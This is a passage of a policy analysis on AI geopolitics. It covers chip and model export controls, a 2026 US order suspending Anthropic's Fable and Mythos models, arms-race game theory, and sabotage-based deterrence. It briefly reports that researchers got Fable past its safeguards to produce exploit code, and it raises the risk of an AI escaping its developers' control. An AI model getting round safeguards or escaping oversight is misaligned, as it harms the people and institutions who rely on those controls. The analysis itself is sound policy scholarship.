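Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reports a similar extension for rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. Such short extensions maintain the threat of curbs, because mines and refineries take years to build. Trump predicted in November that the United States would catch up on rare earths within ten months, but Dexter Roberts's newsletter *Trade War* reports that his claim met with scepticism.

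China's 99% share of gallium somewhat overstates its power. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so other countries could produce it if they accepted higher costs. The United States would still have to manage until new plants opened, which would take years.

China called the November chip rule a breach of the two presidents' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but it extended the minerals truce. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while US agencies decided what they wanted. Both countries have a reason to hold back, because each can hurt the other before replacements can be found.

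### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic was ordered to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those on its own staff.

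The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

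On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved US organisations use Mythos again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still coordinating with the government over when its international partners could return, even though it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

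Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. He also said that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published its assessment, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, so outsiders can't resolve the disagreement.

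The legal basis is also uncertain. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked the department what evidence it had of a "military intelligence end use", which they understood to be the ground for its action, and whether it had skipped a required public process. The department's action was the first known US export control on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

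The November chip rule abolished the only standing US control on the weights of advanced models (the numbers that training produces), a control BIS had never enforced. But BIS can still impose controls on individual companies by letter. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools" it can use if they don't cooperate before a release. Foreign customers have no standing rule to help them predict the next suspension.

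### Whether a country that relies on foreign models is secure

Reliance on foreign models does not by itself make a country insecure. Most countries import oil or medicines and manage well enough if they have stocks and several suppliers. During the June suspension, most Fable users could move to an older Anthropic model within hours, so for them it was more a nuisance than a disaster.

Mythos was harder to replace because, by Anthropic's account, no other model was as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The EU had gained access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A second American supplier would have been little help, because it would have been under the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan,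 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners.

A cut-off becomes more dangerous as AI does more of a country's work, so a country that is secure in 2026 could become insecure without changing supplier. If AI does 5% of the work and the next-best model is nine-tenths as good, a cut-off reduces output by 0.5% while it lasts. If AI does 60% of the work and the fallback is only half as good, output falls by 30%. By then, many of the people who used to do the work may have left the field or lost their skills.

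Few governments appear to have checked whether their hospitals, banks and power companies could keep working for several months without any AI model that a single foreign government can switch off, though this would be a sensible test.

### Choices for countries without frontier developers

A country could build its own model. It could perform 10^26 operations by running 32,000 Nvidia H200 chips for 90 days at 40% of their top speed. At $27,000 each, the chips would cost just under $900 million, which many governments could afford. However, leading models need more computing power than this, and developers also pay for staff, electricity and failed experiments. The chips would still come from Nvidia, so the country's dependence would move to an earlier step in the supply chain. But the country would gain some time, because stopping chip sales does not switch off the chips already installed.

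Open-weight models are much cheaper. A foreign government can block the next version but can't recall copies already downloaded. Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, was among the models that reproduced Fable's exploit in Anthropic's tests, so for some tasks an alternative from outside the United States already exists. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a country that relied on their developers for updates would still depend on a foreign supplier. It would also need to check the models for hidden flaws.

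Countries can pool computing power. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, more than most member states would buy alone. Members would need to agree beforehand who gets priority in an emergency, because they would all want to use the machines at once.

A government could also negotiate guaranteed access. In the formula above, a promise of 90 days' notice works like 90 extra days of stock. Chatham House reports that G7 members discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for the most advanced models. Such a promise is worth little if the supplier's government can change the list of partners at any time, so buyers may want something to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Both could ask for assured access to models in return for enforcing US chip controls,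 though neither could easily threaten the United States, which helps to defend them.

For most countries, the best start is probably to keep tested open-weight models and enough local computing power to run essential services, and to continue buying the best foreign models for everything else. This costs far less than competing at the frontier and makes an access agreement less urgent.

### What twenty middle powers have put into law

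*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how jurisdictions without a frontier developer regulate general-purpose models. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no such developer but has a market, regional influence or rules that give it some leverage over how companies use the models. France and Canada qualify because their best-known developers, Mistral and Cohere, fall below the 10^26 threshold for estimated compute.

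Schwab and colleagues recorded provisions on assessing risks, testing models, banning certain uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Most duties fall on companies that use AI, often because an older law already covered them.

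These numbers are unweighted counts of provisions, so one strong law can look weaker than a dozen vague guidelines. The study also leaves out policies to secure compute or access, even though securing these is the more urgent problem for many of these governments. It therefore measures their control over risk better than their economic security.

Views differ on whether a middle power can use its market as leverage. One view that Schwab and colleagues discuss is that European rules change little elsewhere, because a developer can give Europe extra documents while selling the same model everywhere. Another is that the EU's code of practice covers the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can constrain frontier developers at all. He thinks that pursuing sovereignty will leave these countries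 on a "permanent periphery" and that they would do better to govern how people use the models.

### Whether controls buy time or speed up rivals

Supporters of export controls argue that a country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and test its models, but that if its rival is only a few weeks behind, any delay could lose it the lead. Controls on chips are meant to widen the gap.

The Institute for Progress expected China to get about 40% of its compute from renting and smuggling. If the November rule and better policing eliminated all of that, China would need less than three months to make up the loss at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Korinek described. The delay would be longer if controls also slowed the growth of its remaining supply. China would also have fewer chips to run its models on, so it would have fewer AI agents working at once. Even so, a three-month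 delay would help safety only if American developers used the time for safety work, which the chip rules don't require.

Critics reply that controls push rivals to manage without the supply. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Beijing's treatment of the H200 partly supports him, since China now turns away chips that its companies want in order to protect demand for domestic ones. But offering to sell the chips again, as he wanted, did not restore China's old dependence on American supply. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, so the 2022 controls may have sped up the effort but did not start it.

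Controls can affect allies in the same way. A European company that lost access to Fable for 18 days has a reason to try a Chinese open-weight model, even if it distrusts China.

Both arguments can be right over different periods. Controls reduce a rival's compute at once, while new factories and machines take years to build. If AI that can outdo the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the early shortage matters most, because China's substitutes will come too late to affect who builds it first. If it arrives in the 2040s, the controls will probably have stopped providing leverage long before then, and American companies will have lost Chinese customers and will face new competitors from China. The value of controls on chip-making machines depends less on the arrival date than the value of controls on chips, because the machines take longest to replace.

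## The race for superintelligence and the risk of conflict

Supporters of export controls often assume that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and that the winner will stay ahead permanently. A government that believes this has reason to hurry and to slow its rival by whatever means it can. The race could therefore do great harm even if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

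### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AGI. The argument runs:

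- Superintelligence is near.
- The first country to control it will gain a lasting advantage over all the others.
- A rival will keep going whatever we do.
- A country that holds back will therefore lose.

Many supporters of racing accept that AI could be dangerous but argue that slowing its development would also slow safety research, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and will need them as assistants. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument in detail before rejecting it.

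The lasting advantage in this argument is usually a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. A country with better AI than its rivals might earn more from exports and have better weapons without having this advantage, because it might still be unable to force a nuclear power to obey it.

### Whether superintelligence is near

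Forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They use AGI to mean AI that matches or exceeds people in most economically useful cognitive work, which falls well short of superintelligence. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, advises governments to prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years.

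Preparing for superintelligence to arrive early is sensible even if that is unlikely, but racing is a bet that it will. If superintelligence arrived in 2040, a country that began racing in 2026 would have run the risks of hurrying for 14 years, and its rivals would have had most of that time to catch up.

### Whether the first country would keep its lead

The best reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI may take over AI research. Suppose one country is six months ahead when AI makes its research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace.

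So far, though, followers have caught up quickly. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. That comparison is from early 2025 and measures test performance, not military power. Followers can also copy a leader's model by stealing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop a determined effort by a leading state. A thief would still need the chips to run a stolen model on a large scale.

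Even before the digital era, weapons developed in one country soon reached others with the means to build them, according to an article in Lawfare. The article predicts that AI will spread even faster, in a competition with "no finish line". A military advantage from AI may also depend on the size of the gap, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. On an imagined scale of capability, an AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose AI was at level 15, but not one whose AI was at level 29. Military strength also requires factories, because even a brilliant weapon design is little use until someone has built thousands of copies.

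Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to domination. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, notes that a country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Even an exotic attack, such as tiny drones that jam missile launchers, would probably miss some launchers. Dozens of warheads could survive, and few leaders would try to dominate a country that could still destroy their cities.

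A country could still gain a decisive advantage. Rivals caught up quickly when people were doing most of the research, which is weak evidence about what would happen once AI does most of it. But an AI that improved fast enough to create such a lead would also be harder to control, and if it escaped its owners, no country would have the advantage.

### Whether a rival will keep going

In mid-2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no true race under way. Governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers gave their models away. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found nothing in China's rhetoric or investment to suggest that it was racing to AGI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, says most reports still describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest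 in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

Governments can hide their plans, and China's push for its own chips is consistent with either racing or wanting independence. But the premise also leaves out how China's choice depends on what its rivals do. A country that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join. Holding back would weaken the rival's incentive but not eliminate it, because companies would still want to sell better models.

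### When restraint loses and when it can hold

Researchers at RAND developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s, and RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies it to AGI. The table uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers for the racing argument. The first number in each pair is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
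|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose racing can cause a disaster that hurts both countries, such as losing control of an AI. In an invented example, the chance of disaster is 10% if one country races and 20% if both do, and a disaster gives each country a payoff of −10. A country that races alone gets 4 if there is no disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6.

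| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | −1, 2.6 |
| US races | 2.6, −1 | −0.4, −0.4 |

Each country now does better by holding back if its rival does, but still does better by racing if its rival races. With these numbers, each should hold back if it is more than 60% sure that the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for a rabbit if they doubt each other. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the stag hunt to explain nuclear deterrence.

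The game the countries are playing depends on the size of the risk. A country no longer benefits from being the only one to race once racing carries more than about a 7% chance of disaster, or 1% if disaster has a payoff of −100. If a second country joining the race raised the risk above 25%, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

Whether the United States and China have a reason to slow down also depends on whether an accident would harm both. An escaped AI would threaten everyone, but China might not mind an accident that damaged only the American power grid. And the danger has to come from hurrying, since a risk that was the same at any speed would give neither country a reason to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that hurrying does add risk, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for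 safety work before a more powerful one replaces it.

In the stag hunt, inspections might be enough to sustain an agreement, because each country would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country would race even if it knew its rival was holding back, so an agreement would also need a penalty larger than the 1 point a country would gain by cheating.

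Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own numbers don't quite describe a stag hunt. They lower the value of racing alone to 3, because the advantage may not last, and the value of a two-sided race to 1, because of the risks. Racing and holding back are then equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. A cautious government would therefore race unless it thought, as they argue, that its own restraint would influence its rival.

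More elaborate models are mostly discouraging. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game in which cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other instead. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option to strike first makes the rivalry worse. Root has to add shared dangers that accumulate over time before finding conditions for cooperation on stopping the spread of dangerous AI.

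In theory, repeated dealings can sustain cooperation because players who cheat can be punished later. But Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, points out that this requires patient players who can observe each other's actions and expect the game to continue. A country that expects to win permanently has no reason to fear later punishment. As evidence that competition overrides good intentions, he cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Those countries were already fighting, though, so their experience is weak evidence of how rivals at peace would behave.

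### How a race could start a war

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd list five problems: the sudden appearance of "wonder weapons", broader shifts in power, amateurs who gain the ability to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability. Instability could cause a war even if none of the other four had occurred yet.

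A preventive attack is one a country makes because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose leaders see a 20% chance that a rival's AI project will let it dominate them, which they would count as a loss of 100. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project, but retaliation and other damage would mean a loss of 15. The attack would reduce their expected loss from domination by only 10 (20% × 100 × 50%), so they wait. If an intelligence report leads them to raise their estimate to 40%, the reduction becomes 20 and an attack looks worthwhile, even if the report is wrong.

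RAND researchers examined three scenarios of this kind in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They judged the probability of war low overall, but thought an attack more likely from a country trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. One plausible reason is that the country with AGI would expect to win. Past cases offer some support for this. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, while Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq could do little to retaliate.

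Leaders' beliefs about AGI matter as much as its capabilities. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the RAND paper, in his newsletter Import AI, that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, saw something similar in exercises about a sudden AGI breakthrough. Participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and wanted it so quickly that the US government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Washington's decision to call all AI "super intelligence" will not help foreign analysts judge what it has built.

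The same fears could lead to a crisis over Taiwan. US controls already keep many of TSMC's most advanced chips from China, so a blockade of the island would hurt American AI projects more than Chinese ones. That gives Beijing one more reason to act if it thinks it is losing. But chips already in data centres would keep running, so a blockade would be a poor way to stop a project months from success. A blockade would also cut off ordinary chips that Chinese factories buy from Taiwan in large numbers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want the United States to make advanced AI chips at home so that its supply doesn't depend on the island.

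AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might help a country find a rival's missiles and submarines, or attack the rival's command systems with autonomous weapons. The rival might prepare to launch at the first warning, even if it only suspected that the other side had these abilities. Faster decisions would leave less time to notice a mistake or use a hotline.

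In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations more stable by bringing clarity. A long period in which nobody knows who is ahead could be dangerous. But clarity would reduce tension only if both sides could see that neither was about to dominate the other.

### RAND's eight scenarios

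*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight possible futures, with particular attention to whether a few actors or many develop AGI. Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of them. In "The New '90s", a few developers build AGI and the United States pulls ahead, much as it did after the Soviet Union collapsed. In "Cold War 2", many developers build it and America's rivals, especially China, grow stronger. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to stop development.

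These futures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show how much the argument for racing leaves out. Its advocates assume that the choice is between an American and a Chinese version of "The New '90s". If "Cold War 2" is more realistic, winning by a few months gains little. "The Corked Bottle" resembles the stag hunt, except that countries restrain themselves only after a disaster has shown that the risk is real. Governments can't count on the first disaster being survivable yet large enough to persuade them.

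### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known plan for avoiding such a war relies on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks, a safety researcher, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it, and that the rival, expecting this, should not try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could still retaliate.

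The sabotage would come in stages. A state would start by spying on the project. It might then get an insider to corrupt the training data so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Bombing the data centre would be a last resort, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it would probably be unnecessary.

This argument assumes that governments share the fear behind it. The IAPS analysis puts the chance that China will come to see American superintelligence as this kind of threat at about 70%. The argument needs several premises to hold at once. If there were four independent premises, each 70% likely, the chance that all were true would be about a quarter.

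To deter a rival from building superintelligence, a state has to know when the rival is close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the deterrence plan's proponents admit. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing or whether someone has found a better training method. Even METR's evaluators, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, could only roughly estimate how much Anthropic's research had sped up, and spies would usually have much less information.

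False alarms would also be common if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose a rival makes a bid in 5% of years, and spies detect 90% of bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About two-thirds of their warnings would then be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spies alone. Inspections would help a great deal, but the plan would then depend on much of the cooperation that a treaty needs.

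**The ability to disrupt.** Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Mazarr disagrees, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are less drastic, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wartime very few have severely damaged a chosen target. AI could also help defenders fix security flaws. And sabotage can't erase what researchers have learned, so better training methods and chips would eventually let them continue with smaller, scattered data centres. Sabotage might delay superintelligence, but it would be a poor way to prevent it permanently.

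Each side needs to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve AI with little human help. This is a more useful limit than "superintelligence" because a state could act before it was too late. But OpenAI's agents already do some of its research tasks on their own, and nobody has agreed how much automation is too much. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says Washington must give rivals a clear warning about "destabilizing" AI projects, but China would probably consider OpenAI's projects destabilizing too.

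**Controlled escalation.** To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on which responses are more serious than others, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both sides watch for a moment that neither can identify. Better defences could make matters worse, because if they stopped hacking and covert sabotage from working, a frightened government would have only missiles left.

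Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because nuclear peace lasted when neither side could gain by striking first, whereas this plan requires both sides to be ready to do so. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states would threaten sabotage anyway, and that suitable safeguards could turn that impulse into stable deterrence. This is a fair answer to the charge that the plan creates the danger, but it does not show that the sabotage would work or that a government could keep the response limited. Wildeford is among those who doubt it, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

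### Surviving a rival's lead

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep investing to avoid falling far behind, gather better intelligence on the other, and spread out and protect its data centres so that a first strike would achieve little. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, which would give both countries time to adjust.

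In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue that the belief in a lasting first-mover advantage is itself a security risk, because it drives the all-out race. They propose making sure that the United States could withstand whatever happens, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

Stronger defences are worth having under almost any forecast, since they also help against criminals and accidents. However, both plans do little about an AI that escapes its developer. They may also conflict with a treaty to limit AI, because data centres hidden and scattered to survive an attack are harder for inspectors to find.

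### Deregulating to win

The race has already influenced domestic lawmaking. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. Abiri calls the reasoning behind such measures the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects its claims that dropping safety rules will produce a lasting lead, speed up innovation and make the country safer.

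Abiri's point about the lead is strong. If rivals catch up within months, a country that abandons its safeguards gets a brief advantage and keeps the dangers. But such a short lead also limits what national rules can do. A country could forbid its own developers to release a model that helps people make biological weapons, and a foreign company could still release one a few months later. Abiri's evidence therefore supports shared international rules even more than national ones.

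The evidence on innovation is weaker because much of it comes from environmental law. Abiri cites a review which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. He also credits such rules with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, although both companies received generous public support too. AI rules could harm competitiveness more if they delayed a release by months, because AI models go out of date that quickly.

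The security argument for regulation can hold even if regulation has drawbacks. Abiri warns of AI-generated propaganda and cyberattacks in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, measures success by a country's gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. If one country gained 10 a year from AI and lost 5 to accidents, while a more careful one gained 8 and lost 1, the careful country would have the larger net gain. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy.

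Some rules would help even a country determined to race. A law requiring developers to protect their models from theft would cost them money and perhaps slow them down, but without it, a rival could steal models they had paid to develop.

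## What existing institutions can and cannot do

A government can make its own AI developers test and protect their models, but it needs help from other governments to make developers abroad do the same. The quickest way to work with those governments is through existing organisations. These are much better at containing a financial crisis than at influencing how companies build AI.

### Five tests of institutional fit

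Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, looks at how well institutions fit the externalities of AI, which are the effects of a decision on people who had no part in it. For example, a developer that skips a safety test to release a model a month early keeps the extra revenue, while people in other countries bear part of the risk. Five questions help to judge whether an international body fits a problem like this:

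- Mandate: have its members given it this job?
- Membership: do the countries that cause the problem belong to it?
- Information: can it find out what is happening if nobody volunteers to tell it?
- Speed: can it act before the damage is done?
- Power to compel: what happens to a member that refuses?

| Body | What it can reach | Members | Information | Speed | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
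| IMF | Countries short of foreign currency, and risks to the world economy | 191 countries | Economic data and regular reviews of each member | Weeks for an emergency loan | Loan conditions for borrowers, advice for everyone else |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Banks, funds and their suppliers, through national supervisors | Authorities from 24 economies and the EU | Whatever supervisors share | Hours for a call, years for a standard | None, but members review one another |
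| G20 | Anything its members agree to discuss | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None of its own | Leaders usually meet once a year | None |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Tariffs and trade bans | 166 members | Members' own notifications | Years for a dispute | Can authorise retaliation, but appeals have stalled |
| UN Security Council | Threats to international peace | 15 countries, five of them with a veto | Whatever governments and UN staff report | Hours to days | Can bind every UN member |
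| Network of AI safety institutes | Methods for testing models | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Models that developers agree to share | Weeks for a joint test | None |

The IMF identified the circular deals between AI companies and their suppliers, but it can't make anyone unwind them because the countries where most AI companies are based don't borrow from it. The United States can also block the IMF's biggest decisions, which need 85% of the votes, because it holds about a sixth of them. According to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pressed the IMF and the World Bank to return to their core missions of macroeconomic stability and development. Those missions would clearly cover a market crash caused by AI, but not testing models for danger.

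The Financial Stability Board coordinates finance ministries, central banks and supervisors. Its standards have no legal force until members put them into national law. Andrew Bailey, the board's chair and governor of the Bank of England, said in October that he was more hopeful than a month earlier that countries would align their AI testing standards, according to Business Standard's *AI risks may outweigh benefits without safeguards, warns IMF chief*.

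A government can challenge another country's limits on chip exports at the WTO, as China did in December 2022 when it filed a complaint against the first US chip controls. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO, whose rules contain an exception for it. A ruling might not have settled much. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington has blocked new appointments, so a country that loses can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

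Only the Security Council can act fast and bind all countries. Seventeen days after the September 2001 attacks on the United States, it ordered every country to freeze terrorists' funds. But the United States and China, whose AI developers matter most, can each veto its decisions.

The safety institutes have the most technical knowledge. In November 2024 they began working as a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network lets them compare testing methods but gives them no right of access to models.

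### Why finance has working bodies and AI control has almost none

Governments created most of the financial bodies after financial crises, and AI hasn't yet caused a disaster on that scale. In June 1974 German authorities closed Herstatt Bank at the end of the working day. The bank had already received Deutschmarks from its trading partners but had not yet paid them dollars in New York, where it was still morning. By the end of the year central bankers had set up the Basel Committee to coordinate the supervision of international banks. The G20 followed the Asian financial crisis, and its leaders began meeting after the crash of 2008, as The Straits Times' *US snubs IMF, World Bank chiefs from Trump's G-20 leaders summit* (2026) recounts. The leaders created the FSB in 2009.

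A disaster might not be enough, because governments' interests differ too. No country gains when a foreign bank collapses owing money to its own banks, but many officials in Washington or Beijing would be pleased if a rival's AI project collapsed. Dafoe considers security competition between great powers one of the hardest things to govern. He thinks building competent global institutions for powerful AI would have no historical parallel, though it may ultimately be necessary.

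International cooperation on finance could also build on existing national supervisors. By 1974, officials in the rich countries had a legal right to inspect banks and could share what they learned. The United States has no federal regulator with a general right to inspect a frontier developer's models. Bank supervisors can also agree roughly on what to measure, such as how much of a bank's lending is funded by shareholders' money, but there is no accepted measure of how close a model is to escaping its developer's control.

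Financial regulators have moved slowly, however. The Basel Committee took 14 years, until 1988, to agree on its first capital standard, and its rules did not prevent the 2008 crisis. If AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, a negotiation that long would finish too late to help.

### The Miami G20

The G20 has no charter or permanent staff, so the country that holds its presidency strongly influences what it discusses. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the United States cut 16 working groups to four tracks and placed AI under innovation, alongside advanced manufacturing. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

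The G20 summit in Miami is due on 14 and 15 December. The United States has not invited the heads of the IMF and the World Bank, who regularly attend. *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026) reports that it left out the UN too. The White House had said in 2025 that it wanted a shorter guest list, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio still expected 34 countries, including 12 to 14 observers. The IMF can send its papers without Georgieva, its managing director, but nobody else at the summit would have the job of warning leaders about an AI-led crash.

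On 4 December, diplomats were still arguing over parts of the final G20 declaration, according to RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026). Trump said that Xi Jinping would attend the Miami summit (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026), but he doubted that Vladimir Putin would.

The G20's difficulties go beyond who is invited. Before the Bangkok meetings, its finance ministers had struggled to reach consensus on trade imbalances and government debt, according to The Business Times' *Can the IMF adapt to a world transformed by debt and AI?*, even though the G20 has discussed both subjects for years. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and plans to give priority to debt and international finance and to invite the two institutions' heads to its summit in Manchester that November.

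### Laws and promises already made

The EU has the strongest law on advanced models. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of models, and order developers to restrict models or withdraw them from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

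Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk" and report serious incidents. The Act uses this term for large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society, a broader meaning than in finance. It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Act gives the Commission real power over what companies sell in Europe, but much less over what they train and use internally in California or Hangzhou.

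The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. The treaty will bind only the countries that ratify it, and it takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It still appeared to be short of that number in mid-2026. The treaty would help people challenge decisions that public agencies make with AI, but it would do little about the AI race because it exempts national security and defence.

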